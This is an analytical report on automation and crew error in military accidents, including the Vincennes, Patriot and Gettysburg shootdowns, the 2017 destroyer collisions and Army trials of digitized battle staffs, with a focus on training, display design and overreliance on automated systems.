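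The F-14 label came from an IFF reply. The sailor responsible for identification saw a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, although AEGIS recorded no such reply from the airliner. His equipment queried a small area that he had to move by hand, and he had apparently left it over the airfield for about 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The reply he attributed to the airliner was real, but it probably came from a military aircraft on the ground.

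The crew also had reason to expect a fighter, because intelligence reports had placed F-14s at Bandar Abbas. Fogarty concluded that once someone had announced an F-14, the sailor calling out the aircraft's movements unconsciously made new readings fit that identification, which the inquiry called "scenario fulfillment". The pilots did not answer radio warnings either, but they may not have been monitoring the distress frequency used for the civilian warnings.

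An officer told Rogers that the contact might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. The captain of the frigate USS *Sides*, which was tracking the same aircraft, judged that it was not a threat. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat. During that time, his ship was also turning hard to keep a gun on the boats.

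A later theory is that a change of track number misled the crew into thinking the airliner was descending. The *Vincennes* first tracked the airliner as 4474, and the data link then merged that track with another ship's track of the same aircraft, 4131. The number 4474 went to a distant American attack aircraft that was descending. Anyone who then typed in 4474 would have read that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's. This would help to explain why several people remembered a descent, but the inquiry attributed the error to stress and expectation.

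On either account, nobody seems to have decided that AEGIS was wrong about the height, and a crew that had believed the recorded height would have known that the aircraft was climbing. The case is therefore a poor example of either distrust or excessive trust in automation. AEGIS recorded the height correctly but made it hard to see. The large screens showed each contact's position and heading, but not its height. To find the height, a sailor had to select the track and read a number on a small display. That number gave only the present height, so he had to read it twice and remember the first reading to tell a climb from a descent.

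### What the Navy learned about displays

In 1990 the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, largely because of the *Vincennes*. Its researchers built a prototype display for a ship's captain and the officer who directs its weapons. One panel plotted a contact's height against its distance from the ship, so a climb appeared as a rising line. Another listed the evidence for and against the contact being hostile.

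Eight pairs of experienced officers worked through simulated encounters with and without the prototype. With it, they asked fewer questions to establish basic facts and took more of the defensive steps the situation required. The sample was small and no lives were at stake. But the height panel addressed a specific failure on the *Vincennes*, and the list of evidence would have shown how much of the case for identifying the aircraft as an F-14 rested on one brief IFF reply.

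The programme also studied teamwork. Crews practised reviewing their mistakes after each exercise and passing on information before anyone asked for it. A better display can't help if the person who notices that the aircraft is climbing doesn't tell anyone.

These displays would have helped the Patriot crews of 2003 much less. They would have plotted wrong tracks more clearly without correcting them, and their lists of evidence would have repeated any errors made by the classification software.

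### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery guarding the base detected the second jet, and the battery's computer misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar signals. The jet did not answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The crew of the battery had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

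The American investigators concluded that the jet's IFF was probably not working, according to *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's study of the Patriot and *Gettysburg* cases. The Royal Air Force's board also criticised Patriot's rules of engagement and the criteria it used to recognise anti-radiation missiles. The criteria were broad enough to cover missiles from all over the world, although nobody expected Iraq to fire one. If the crew had waited, the computer might have corrected the classification as the jet flew on.

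The crew also had little outside information because the battery's communications equipment had not arrived. They could not see the wider air picture and reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. A headquarters that knew two Tornados were returning could have questioned the track.

The second shootdown, on 2 April, began with a precaution that commanders took after the loss of the Tornado. They wanted a second look before any Patriot fired, so they had crews put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. The computer could then choose a target but could not fire at it. This account comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s.

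Radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, switched on its seeker, detected a US Navy F/A-18 and hit it, killing the pilot.

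Hawley (2007) wrote in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In his later account, the original track came from interference, not from an aircraft. Better software for telling jets from missiles might have saved the Tornado, but it would not necessarily have removed this false track.

### How bad is 18 per cent?

Of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the main fighting of 2003, nine hit ballistic missiles and two hit friendly jets, a friendly-fire rate of 18 per cent. With so few engagements, that figure is very uncertain. By a standard method, two cases in 11 are consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent.

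The rate also depends on how many real missiles there were to shoot at. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared the nine missile engagements with about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the system wrongly labels a share *e* of those flights as missiles, then

share of engagements that hit friends = 41,000*e* / (41,000*e* + 9)

If the system misidentified one flight in 20,000 as a missile, it would produce about two false missiles, and 18 per cent of engagements would be against friendly aircraft. At one in 4,000, it would produce about ten, and more than half of engagements would be against friendly aircraft. Most flights never passed near a Patriot battery, so the error rate for those that did must have been higher than one in 20,000. The calculation still shows how a system can correctly identify nearly everything it tracks and yet be dangerous whenever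 it reports an enemy.

An engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic was adapted from Safeguard, an American system built to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Letting one warhead through would have been a catastrophe, and there was little risk of hitting friendly aircraft because few fly that high, whereas many were flying over Kuwait.

### Hawley's argument that the crews did as they were trained

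In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air-defence branch, asked the laboratory why crews had shot at the wrong aircraft. He was worried about what he called operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team accepted that the crews had shown automation bias, but traced it to decisions others had made years earlier.

Patriot's designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out whether people could do that job. Operational tests then showed that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Later upgrades did not fully fix this, and crew training did not cover the problem. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army became more confident in the system, cut crew training and put less experienced people at the controls.

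The training that remained taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The Army's board of inquiry criticised this training for relying on "rote drills". Shukla quotes a Patriot platoon leader who thought the crowded practice battles were unrealistic and said that "all it trains you to do is just react".

By this argument, a crew that fired at the Tornado's track was doing its job properly. The standard in the first section leads to a similar conclusion about the crew. A pause would have added little risk where nobody expected anti-radiation missiles, so firing at once was overreliance. But the crew had not chosen the classification criteria or the training and could not learn how often the computer was wrong, so the overreliance was the organisation's.

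In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned against using Patriot in automatic mode, so his criticism can't easily be dismissed as hindsight. One of the inquiry's technical specialists later told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong. But his case lacks a comparison with a force trained differently. The crews that hit nine missiles had the same kind of training, and no one knows how many of those missiles, or how many friendly jets, a slower and more sceptical force would have hit.

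His explanation also fits the Tornado better than the F/A-18. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready believed he still had to decide whether to fire, so he was not accepting the computer's advice without thinking. He had either forgotten or never known that his order would lead to a launch. The board recommended a reprimand because he had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair and said the board was judging the officer with hindsight.

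After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Waiting for permission would often have been too slow against a ballistic missile, but Iraq fired no more of them. The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which keeps the system from firing at a track until an operator agrees. This removes the hazard that caught the officer at battalion headquarters unawares. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley called it a better answer than leaving launchers on standby.

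Training changed less. Instructors began using situations like those of 2003 and showed crews how to question a classification, but Hawley reported in 2017 that the time spent on training had not increased substantially. He warned that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is effectively fully automatic, because operators who cannot judge the computer's classification can only accept it. He thought even good operators might struggle, because they must watch a screen on which almost nothing goes wrong and then intervene within seconds when something does.

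### USS *Gettysburg*, December 2024

The *Gettysburg* was in charge of air and missile defence for the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts. On the evening of 21 December 2024, GMT, the carrier's jets attacked Houthi positions in Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than expected, and the strike group spent several hours defending itself.

Shortly before midnight, most of the carrier's aircraft had landed, but a few were still in the air, including two F/A-18s returning from refuelling other jets. The *Gettysburg* detected them at 23:23 and announced at 23:24 that it was engaging the first, according to Shukla. Marine Corps Times puts the launches between 23:25 and 23:26. Either way, the crew fired no more than about three minutes after detecting the jets. The first missile destroyed the leading jet after its two crew had ejected. A second, fired some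 40 seconds after the first, passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

The *Gettysburg* had two automatic ways to identify the jets as friendly, their IFF replies and the positions they reported over Link 16, but both systems were in poor condition. The watch officer's log recorded an average of 11 IFF faults a day in the week before the shootdown, and five more in the last five hours. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that investigators found old IFF returns left on the display and replies that the system had failed to match to tracks.

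The ship had not reported these faults up the chain of command. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. They also believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. Their displays correctly tagged the two jets as "unknown", but the crew took them for cruise missiles.

Information identifying the aircraft as friendly was available elsewhere. The leading jet was passing 2,000 feet and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the ship had reported a missile, and then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

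After the first report of an engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes. The strike group used command by negation, in which a subordinate may act unless a superior objects. Patriot's automatic mode works in much the same way, except that the subordinate is a computer. This arrangement saves time when the subordinate is right, but a superior's silence counts as approval even if the superior is only confused. A prompt order could not have prevented the first launch, but it might have prevented the second. The ship was also tracking a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

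### Faulty equipment or too little joint training

Investigators criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They found an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), does not mention either finding. It lists as causes too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague is about to make a mistake.

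Good evidence supports the training explanation. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. No one on the carrier could remember anyone from the air and missile defence team attending the rehearsal for the strike. The cruiser's crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing, and these left out the plan for the defending fighters. When commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence that night, the *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised enough to call his superiors about it.

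The two explanations describe different mistakes, and invented figures show how each could have led to the same shot. Suppose that working IFF gets a reply from 95 per cent of friends and none from enemies. Silence then multiplies the odds that a contact is hostile by 20. If Link 16 has the same reply rates and fails independently, silence on both multiplies the odds by 400. But if faults lose half the friendly replies on each system, silence on both should multiply the odds by only about four.

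| What the crew believes | Odds of an enemy before checking | Multiplier for silence | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends are still airborne; both systems are faulty | 1 to 10 | 4 | 0.4 to 1 |
| Friends are still airborne; both systems work | 1 to 10 | 400 | 40 to 1 |
| All friends have landed; both systems are faulty | 10 to 1 | 4 | 40 to 1 |
| All friends have landed; both systems work | 10 to 1 | 400 | 4,000 to 1 |

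With these figures, either false belief is enough to make firing look sensible, and the crew apparently held both. With better joint planning, the crew would have known that jets were still in the air, but if they trusted the broken equipment, they could still have taken the jets' silence as strong evidence of an enemy. A warning about the equipment would also have been of limited use if they thought every friendly aircraft was on deck.

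The equipment faults therefore deserve more weight than the public summary gives them. The crew's trust in IFF is also hard to call a bias in the usual sense, because nobody had warned the new operators about the fault. The people who knew about the repeated failures and did not report them to the crew made the more serious error.

Hodges bore most of the blame. Investigators called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" on the information available to him. But they also found that he had low situation awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. While a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, the crew had to reduce the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the shots. The strike group's radar aircraft also had radar problems. The Navy removed Hodges from command in January 2025.

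The investigation found that people elsewhere in the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. That is a fair criticism of a staff that said nothing for five minutes, but it is less convincing for the first shot, when anyone on the carrier would have had to hear the cruiser's announcement, connect it with the returning jets and object within about a minute.

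The Navy later found that the IFF problem affected other ships. It told reporters that it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in AEGIS and had begun 15 training initiatives. New software may make the faults rarer, but a crew still needs to know at the start of each watch which of its systems are not working.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

Much less is known about the most recent large case. Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at 7:03 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and the US Congress's research service lists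 the three jets as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga (2026) in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*.

The Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, not a missile battery, had shot down all three jets. TWZ noted that the Journal's sources were three people familiar with the first reports, and added that damage to one of the jets was consistent with an air-to-air attack. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, described the Journal's report as uncorroborated more than three months later.

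Three masked pilots told Iranian state television that their low-level raid on an American camp had confused the Kuwaitis, according to Binnie's article. Iranian aircraft were a real danger that week, and a Qatari fighter shot down two of them. But the pilots dated their raid to 1 March, the second day of the war, and the F-15Es were shot down on the morning of the third day in Kuwait. Iran also had an obvious reason to take credit.

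CENTCOM opened an investigation, but no findings appear to be public. Nothing released so far explains why the Kuwaitis thought the jets were hostile, or whether the error came from IFF, a data link, a controller or a pilot's visual identification, so there is no basis for blaming automation. A mistake by a fighter pilot would also raise different questions from one by a Patriot crew.

On 4 December 2026 another American jet, an F-16, crashed near the Strait of Hormuz after what CENTCOM called "incorrect targeting" by a second US aircraft. The pilot ejected and survived, and CENTCOM is still investigating (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Two days later, the Pentagon's chief spokesman said the department would use "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire" from then on (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16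 crash over the Middle East*).

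## The 2017 US Navy collisions and automated ship controls

Two US Navy destroyers collided with merchant ships in Asian waters in the summer of 2017, killing 17 American sailors. The container ship *ACX Crystal* hit USS *Fitzgerald* south-west of Tokyo Bay on 17 June, and the tanker *Alnic MC* hit USS *John S. McCain* near Singapore on 21 August. Neither destroyer was under attack. The *Fitzgerald*'s watch had about 20 minutes to work out where the *Crystal* was going, far longer than the air-defence crews had, but made little use of the equipment that could have shown them. The *McCain*'s steering gear was working, but the crew did not understand the consoles that controlled it.

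### How the *McCain* turned into the tanker

The *McCain* had received a new steering and propulsion control system in 2016. Sailors could steer from five stations, according to the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), Singapore's official investigation. The three that mattered that night were the helm, the lee helm beside it, and aft steering, a separate emergency station. The helmsman normally steered and worked the throttles, but in crowded water the lee helmsman could take them over.

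In the normal computer-assisted mode, two people had to act before steering could pass from one station to another. In backup manual mode, any station could take control without the consent of the station that was steering. The captain, Alfredo Sanchez, had ordered backup mode at about 4:36 a.m. He told investigators that it gave "a more direct form of communication" between console and steering, and that other captains preferred it at times, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019). The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing*, adds that Sanchez had grown used to backup mode partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions during sea trials.

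At 5:19 Sanchez saw the helmsman struggling to steer and adjust the speed at the same time, and told the lee helmsman to take the throttles. During the change, someone also moved the steering to the lee helm. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the steering had probably been taken unilaterally at the lee helm. PassageMaker published the findings in full.

The transfer centred the rudder. The helmsman had been holding it one to four degrees to the right against a current, so the ship began to swing left. His wheel had no effect, so he reported a loss of steering. Neither he nor the sailor next to him knew that the sailor now had control of the rudder.

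Sanchez then ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots, and later to 5. A destroyer has two propellers, and the crew normally links their throttles so that both change together. According to the Singapore investigators, moving the throttles to the lee helm had unlinked them, and the lee helmsman had to relink them by hand. He slowed only the left propeller. The right one stayed at its 20-knot setting for another 68 seconds, which pushed the bow further left. The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) describes the fault slightly differently, with the right throttle still under the helm's control for over a minute. In both accounts, the order to slow down tightened the turn towards the tanker.

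The Singapore investigators' figures show the turn getting faster:

| Time | Course | Speed over ground | Turn to the left, per second | On the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 5:21 | 228° | 18.6 knots | 0.26° | Helmsman reports loss of steering |
| About 5:22 | 216° | 18.6 knots | 0.2° | Crew shows lights for a ship that cannot manoeuvre |
| Before 5:23 | 204° | 16.6 knots | 0.4° | Captain has ordered 10 knots; left propeller slows |
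| About 5:23 | 192° | 15.6 knots | 0.5° | Captain has ordered 5 knots; aft steering has control |
| About 25 seconds later | 183° | 13.8 knots | 0.54° | Helm has briefly taken steering back |
| About 15 seconds before impact | 177° | 11.8 knots | Nearly steady | Right rudder takes effect |

The ship turned about 12 degrees in the first minute, when the rudder was the main problem, and more than 20 in the second, so the unequal propellers seem to have roughly doubled the rate of turn. Aft steering then applied 33 degrees of left rudder. The Singapore investigators describe this as a steering test, while Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* says the station was already set to that angle when it took control.

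Steering control moved between stations four times in the two minutes before the collision. Nobody pressed the console's emergency override button, which would have returned steering control to the bridge. The NTSB found that pressing it when the helmsman first raised the alarm would probably have prevented the accident. The tanker was only about 500 metres away when the trouble began, and its bow broke into a compartment where 12 sailors were sleeping, killing ten of them.

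### What the *Fitzgerald*'s watch could have known

The *Fitzgerald* was heading south at 20 knots on a clear night. Three merchant ships were approaching from the right, and under international rules the destroyer had to keep out of their way. All three were broadcasting their name, satellite position, course and speed by radio on the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which resembles blue force tracking for merchant ships. The watch could have used AIS to tell the three ships apart.

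The *Fitzgerald* supervisors responsible for tracking nearby ships did not use the Automatic Identification System (AIS), according to the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*. One reason was that the ship's main navigation radar console could not load AIS reports, so somebody had to walk over to a separate display and compare the two. The destroyer was also keeping its own AIS transmitter off, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Issues Final Report on USS Fitzgerald Collision* (2020), so the *Crystal*'s crew could not see the destroyer on their own AIS display.

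The radar picture was poor because operators had not tuned the sets properly, and they had come to accept the equipment's faults as routine. At 1:10 a.m., with the *Crystal* 11 nautical miles away, they tried to start a track on it and failed. Seven minutes later the officer of the deck, who was in charge of the bridge, plotted a ship she thought was the *Crystal* and calculated that it would pass 1,500 yards away. The Navy does not know which ship she had plotted.

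The officer of the deck's junior officer saw the *Crystal* at 1:20 and reported that it would cross their path. At 1:22 the junior officer saw it again and recommended slowing down. The officer of the deck replied that slowing would complicate the picture of the surrounding ships.

A compass would have been enough to test the 1,500-yard estimate. If two ships hold steady courses, then

closest distance = present distance × sin(*θ*)

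where *θ* is the angle between the line of sight to the other ship and the path it appears to follow, seen from one's own deck. The *Crystal* closed from 11 miles to 3 miles between 1:10 and 1:25, or at about 32 knots, so it was roughly 5.7 miles away when the junior officer first saw it. For a ship that will pass at 1,500 yards, *θ* is about 7 degrees at 5.7 miles and 14 degrees at 3 miles. Its compass bearing should therefore have shifted by about 7 degrees between 1:20 and 1:25. The bearing of a ship on a collision course hardly shifts at all. At 32 knots the last three miles would take about five and a half minutes, and the ships hit at 1:30 and 34 seconds.

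No one made this check, and the lookouts were watching only the left side. At 1:27 the officer of the deck ordered a right turn, cancelled it within a minute, and then ordered more speed and a hard left turn. The sailor at the helm did not carry out those orders, and a more senior sailor took the wheel at 1:29 and did so.

The Japan Transport Safety Board thought the watch had probably been concentrating on a different container ship, on a parallel course north of the *Crystal*. The board's investigators were not allowed to interview the American crew (The Japan Times, 2019), but the Navy also reported that the officer of the deck confused the *Crystal* with another ship. The *Crystal*'s crew also took no action until about a minute before the impact.

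### Whether either crew relied too much on automation

The officer of the deck on the *Fitzgerald* showed overreliance at one moment, when he or she kept to a radar-based estimate after a colleague had looked outside and disagreed. A bearing check would have taken a few minutes at most, and an error could have caused a collision. But the watch's conduct during the rest of the night was closer to neglect of the equipment. The watch passed several other ships within three miles without working out their courses or calling the captain, as his standing orders required. According to gCaptain, the NTSB identified the probable cause as a failure of seamanship, in that the bridge team did not take early and substantial action to avoid the other ship.

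On the *McCain*, the captain, Sanchez, had turned off part of the automation by using backup mode, which removed the one safeguard against an accidental transfer of steering control. The NTSB later recommended that destroyers with this system stay in computer-assisted modes except in an emergency, which meant relying more on the computer. Sanchez's preference for backup mode was understandable. The steering system had given several minor fault alarms in the preceding days, though he did not mention them as a reason. Eight of the first 12 ships fitted with an earlier version of the system reported occasionally losing throttle control, and the repair took nine months.

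The *McCain*'s crew depended on a system whose basic operations they had not learned, a different failing from believing a wrong display. Three people on the bridge, including the lee helmsman, were on loan from the cruiser USS *Antietam*, which had different controls. Records showed that two of them qualified on the day they reported to the *McCain*. The senior officer responsible for training standards did not understand how to transfer steering between consoles, and the written procedures on the bridge did not explain it.

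Fatigue also contributed. The NTSB found that the watch was acutely tired, especially the lee helmsman. Sanchez wanted the crew to rest, so he delayed calling the specialist team for entering port until 6 a.m., although his second-in-command and navigator had recommended 5 a.m. Calling the team at 5 a.m. would have put a more expert helmsman and lee helmsman at the consoles before the collision. A long day of exercises had also worn out the *Fitzgerald*'s crew. Tiredness helps to explain slow recognition and muddled orders, but rest would not have made up for sailors' lack of training in a procedure.

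The *McCain* had 14 people on its bridge on the morning of the collision, but too few of them knew the console. Crew size is therefore a weaker explanation than it first appears. In the early 2000s the Navy had cut its bridge crews and begun designing consoles for a bridge team of three. It reversed the cuts in 2013, but the instructions for the new consoles were still written for the smaller team.

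### Ding's case against the way the Navy buys software

Ding traces the collision to 2008, when the Navy announced a contract with Northrop Grumman for the bridge system. He argues that military software usually follows a "waterfall" process, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the product, and users try it near the end, when changes are expensive. Users may therefore receive awkward screens, find weaknesses the designers did not foresee, or report faults that no one is willing to fix. He makes the same case about the Patriot and *Vincennes* shootdowns.

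He contrasts this with two older theories. One is that accidents are unavoidable in complicated systems with little slack between steps. The other is that an organisation with experienced operators and a habit of learning from mistakes can run dangerous technology safely, which implies that a well-trained crew would have coped.

Much of the Navy's own evidence supports Ding. Most of the operators reviewers interviewed controlled the throttles with a trackball and buttons because they considered the touch screen unusable. The Navy's leading centre for fitting equipment to its users did not take part in reviewing the bridge upgrades. By contrast, when Boeing introduced electronic flight controls on its 777 airliner, it kept conventional controls and designed them to feel familiar to pilots.

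However, the override button is strong evidence for blaming training rather than design. A crew that had practised responding to a loss of control at the helm would have pressed it, or at least looked at the next console. Other destroyers with the same equipment also commonly used backup mode without having this accident. The NTSB found that the design made the mistake easy, but it named the probable cause as poor Navy oversight, which had led to inadequate training and procedures.

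The two explanations overlap. Before the *McCain*'s refit, the Navy sent the ship an assessment of its training needs that left out the enlisted sailors who stand watch at the helm. A submarine in the same position received a list of the qualifications its crew would lose with the new equipment and a plan for earning them again. The *McCain*'s training gap was therefore partly a product of how the Navy bought and installed the system, as Ding would expect, but the Navy could have closed it without changing the software.

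His theory explains less about the Navy's other accidents that year. It is relevant to the *Fitzgerald*'s separate AIS and radar displays, but not to its lookouts, who watched only one side. The cruiser USS *Lake Champlain* collided with a fishing boat in clear daylight in May, and the *Antietam* damaged its propellers on a shoal in January after its crew misjudged the wind and current. According to the U.S. Navy's review, all four cases involved weak basic seamanship.

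Ding's choice of cases also limits what he can show. He compares three accidents with one success, the planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift, which its developers repaired within 12 hours using advice from the people running the flights. That operation lasted 17 days, and a software failure would have had different consequences from a destroyer losing its steering. A stronger test would include systems built with the waterfall method that have long records of safe operation, and systems that failed despite early advice from users.

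### What the Navy changed

In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would add physical throttles to the bridge system and simplify the touch screens. It had surveyed its crews, and Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who ran its shipbuilding programmes, said that a preference for mechanical controls was "the number-one feedback from the fleet". Ding sees no evidence that users will help with the redesign itself, though the Navy acted on at least one piece of their feedback when it decided to add throttles. A physical lever makes it easier to feel and see that one engine is set differently from the other, but it would not by itself have shown the helmsman which station had control of the steering.

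The Navy also ordered its ships to broadcast on AIS in crowded waters, and later required watch schedules that let sailors sleep at the same time each day. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau reported that the Navy planned to bring back manoeuvring boards, on which sailors plot another ship's movements by hand. The boards would give a bridge team a second estimate of how close another ship will pass, and some practice in making that estimate without a computer.

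The course for new surface officers had time to cover only half of what they needed to qualify, and they were to learn the rest at sea. The Navy had no system for recording their proficiency or even their time on watch, according to *Navy: Training for Surface Warfare Officers Is Failing Them at Sea* (2017). Admiral Phil Davidson, who led the comprehensive review, recommended standard tests of seamanship and navigation throughout an officer's career.

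The effect of the changes is hard to judge. GAO found in 2021 that the Navy was still sending ships to sea with fewer sailors than its own workload studies called for. The Naval Safety Command still warns that controls differ so much between ships that training on one may not prepare a sailor to operate another safely. In 2024 the *Gettysburg*'s crew put up with repeated IFF faults, much as the *Fitzgerald*'s crew had put up with a bad radar, and in February 2025 the carrier *Harry S. Truman* collided with a merchant ship near Port Said, Egypt. These cases do not establish a trend, and a few years without accidents would not be strong evidence that the changes had worked. Accidents had been declining slowly before 2017, and the Navy's reviewers concluded that the decline had given its leaders a false sense of safety.

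## Field tests of digitized battle staffs

Shootdowns and collisions show how crews fail with their equipment, but not how often it helps other crews. Field trials can test this by comparing a unit that has digital maps with units that don't in mock battles. The US Army has run such trials since the mid-1990s, and in them the digital maps gave soldiers a much better view of their own side. The evidence that digitized units also fight better comes mainly from computer simulations and from a brigade that received new vehicles along with its network.

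| Trial | Force | Opponent | Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Force XXI, March 1997 | Brigade of about 5,000 | Resident opposing force, Fort Irwin | Ordinary brigades that had fought there | No significant gain |
| Division experiment, November 1997 | Headquarters staffs, with no combat units in the field | Simulated | A force without digital systems | Gain in the simulation |
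| Division exercise, April 2001 | Brigade of the 4th Infantry Division | Opposing force, Fort Irwin | Billed as a demonstration | Success, according to the Army |
| Stryker brigade, May 2003 | New type of brigade with a network | Opposing force, Fort Polk | Light infantry brigade without a network | Large gain |
| Next Generation Command and Control, July 2026 | Units of the 4th Infantry Division | Opposing force, Fort Irwin | None announced | "Functional but not optimized" |

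### A digital brigade at Fort Irwin, 1997

In March 1997 a brigade of the 4th Infantry Division spent two weeks at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California, fighting the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which plays the enemy for visiting brigades. *Task Force XXI* (Hanna, 1997) describes a force of 5,000 soldiers with computers, satellite-navigation receivers and data radios in more than 900 vehicles. Each screen showed all friendly positions and any reported enemy positions. The computers were prototypes of FBCB2, the tracking system the Army took to Iraq six years later. About 1,200 contractors, roughly one for every four soldiers, came from 48 companies to support the equipment.

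The digital picture showed friendly forces well. Shipley (1998), a British colonel who studied what his army could learn from the American trials, wrote in *Digitizing the Battlefield* that position reports usually arrived within a second and were accurate to about 10 metres. The satellite network of 2003 was much slower. Hanna reported that soldiers liked the system and that it helped commanders considerably.

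The common operating picture was weaker for enemy forces than for friendly ones. Drones and radar aircraft found the opposing force well enough, but staffs had trouble combining the reports and getting the result onto the screens in time. Data traffic also shortened the range of the voice radios, which platoon and company commanders preferred in a fight because voice was faster and let them hear how urgent a report was.

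Shipley also noticed that staffs seemed to take longer to put their information together, and that only a minority of commanders could follow the operating picture and still decide quickly. One would expect this from the laboratory studies of overload, but unfamiliar prototypes probably caused as much of the difficulty as the number of messages did.

The Army's own operational testers could not identify any significant increase in the digitized unit's effectiveness over ordinary brigades that had fought the same opponent, according to GAO's *Battlefield Automation* (1999). The Associated Press (1997) reported that the Pentagon's test office found no increase in killing power, survival or speed "attributable to digitization". The office also counted 32 friendly-fire kills, compared with 28 in the previous three exercises combined, although Shipley thought the unusually large number of vehicles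 might explain some of the increase.

A spokesman for the division replied that the testers had missed the point because this was an experiment, not a pass-or-fail test of the brigade. General William Hartzog, who headed the Army's training and doctrine command, said that about 85 per cent of the prototypes had performed to requirements. Both replies are reasonable, but neither addresses whether the brigade fought better, since equipment can meet its requirements even when the unit using it loses.

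### Why one exercise could not settle the question

The trial was a poor test of digitization, whatever its result. Strayer (1999) explains in *The Use of Advanced Warfighting Experiments to Support Acquisition Decisions*, an Army captain's thesis, that training the brigade took priority. The testers could not interrupt a battle, hold conditions steady or repeat a fight. The brigade was also trying out dozens of new devices and methods at once, some of them immature, so nobody could isolate what each contributed.

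The training centre also sets up its battles so that a visiting brigade is unlikely to win any of them. This is good for training, but it makes the results a poor measure of a brigade's performance, because a moderately better brigade would still lose most of the time.

According to Strayer, RAND, a research organisation with long experience at Fort Irwin, found that a statistically meaningful result needs data from at least 12 exercises. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary brigades win two battles in ten and digitized brigades win four in ten. By a standard formula, testers would need about 80 battles with the network and 80 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even that doubling. At seven battles an exercise, that is 11 or 12 exercises of each kind, and the Army ran one with the network.

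Finding no gain is therefore weak evidence that digital maps are useless, and the faults that testers recorded weaken it further. GAO's *Battlefield Automation* (1998) lists messages that failed to arrive, poor connections, immature computers and inadequate training. The Pentagon's testers also thought that the brigade's tactical skills had suffered because its units had not trained together enough. GAO does not say why they hadn't. If learning to use the computers took up the time, adopting them weakened some of the brigade's older skills.

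The trial was much easier than a war in one respect, because the organisers wanted to study organisation and procedures and did not let the opposing force jam or hack the network. Hanna worried that commanders might grow dependent on complete information and hesitate without it, and asked what would happen to such leaders if the system failed. Equipment often broke down during the two weeks, but the trial was not designed to answer that question.

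### Gains that appeared only in simulation

After the exercise, Army analysts at White Sands, New Mexico, fed the data into a computer model. When they assumed that the brigade had relied more heavily on its digital information than it really had, the model showed an increase in effectiveness. But Hanna reported that the enemy picture was not always accurate or timely, so a real brigade that relied on it as heavily as the modelled one might have done worse.

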